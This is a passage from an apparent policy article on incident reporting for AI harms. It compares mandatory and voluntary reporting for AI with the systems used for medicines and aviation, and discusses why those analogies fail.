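*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a Stanford paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems. It recommends requiring the main AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while letting users and companies that build on their models report other problems voluntarily. Reporting for medicines works in a similar way. Manufacturers must report problems, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily, and doctors who do are protected from civil liability. For AI, the paper recommends starting with a narrow definition of the events that must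 be reported, so that an agency with few staff can handle the reports, and reviewing that definition regularly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds a reason to use separate bodies. Few systems serve both learning and accountability well, because learning requires reporters who do not fear punishment and accountability requires the power to punish. California has mandatory reporting, but its definition of an incident is so narrow that it missed the main incidents of 2026. Voluntary reporting would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the SAFE exchange that the Linux Foundation has proposed.

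### Where the comparison fails

Aviation's voluntary system depends mostly on reports from individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake protects their licence and may avoid dying in a later accident. An AI developer is a company with shareholders, competitors and possible lawsuits to consider, and its model will seldom hurt its own managers. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Removing names from reports also protects AI companies less, because there are so few frontier developers that the source is easier to guess.

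Competition has also made developers reluctant to share information about their training data and technical methods, which investigators may need to explain a failure. Close cooperation like that between airlines and their regulator could give AI companies too much influence over the officials who supervise them.

AI harm is also harder to notice and classify than an aircraft crash, which is obvious and clearly falls under one regulator. A fault in a general-purpose model can delay one person's ambulance and cause another person's job application to be rejected in a different city, and neither may suspect an AI system. A reporting rule that works for aircraft could therefore miss many such cases.

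The figures from other industries measure different things. The two million reports are evidence that pilots use a system, but not of how many accidents it has prevented. The data breach study is stronger evidence because it compares the reporting rules with complaints from consumers, not from the companies. AI has no comparable independent count. An authority that receives few reports cannot tell whether developers had few incidents or reported only some of them. California learned of OpenAI's 80 incidents only by investigating.
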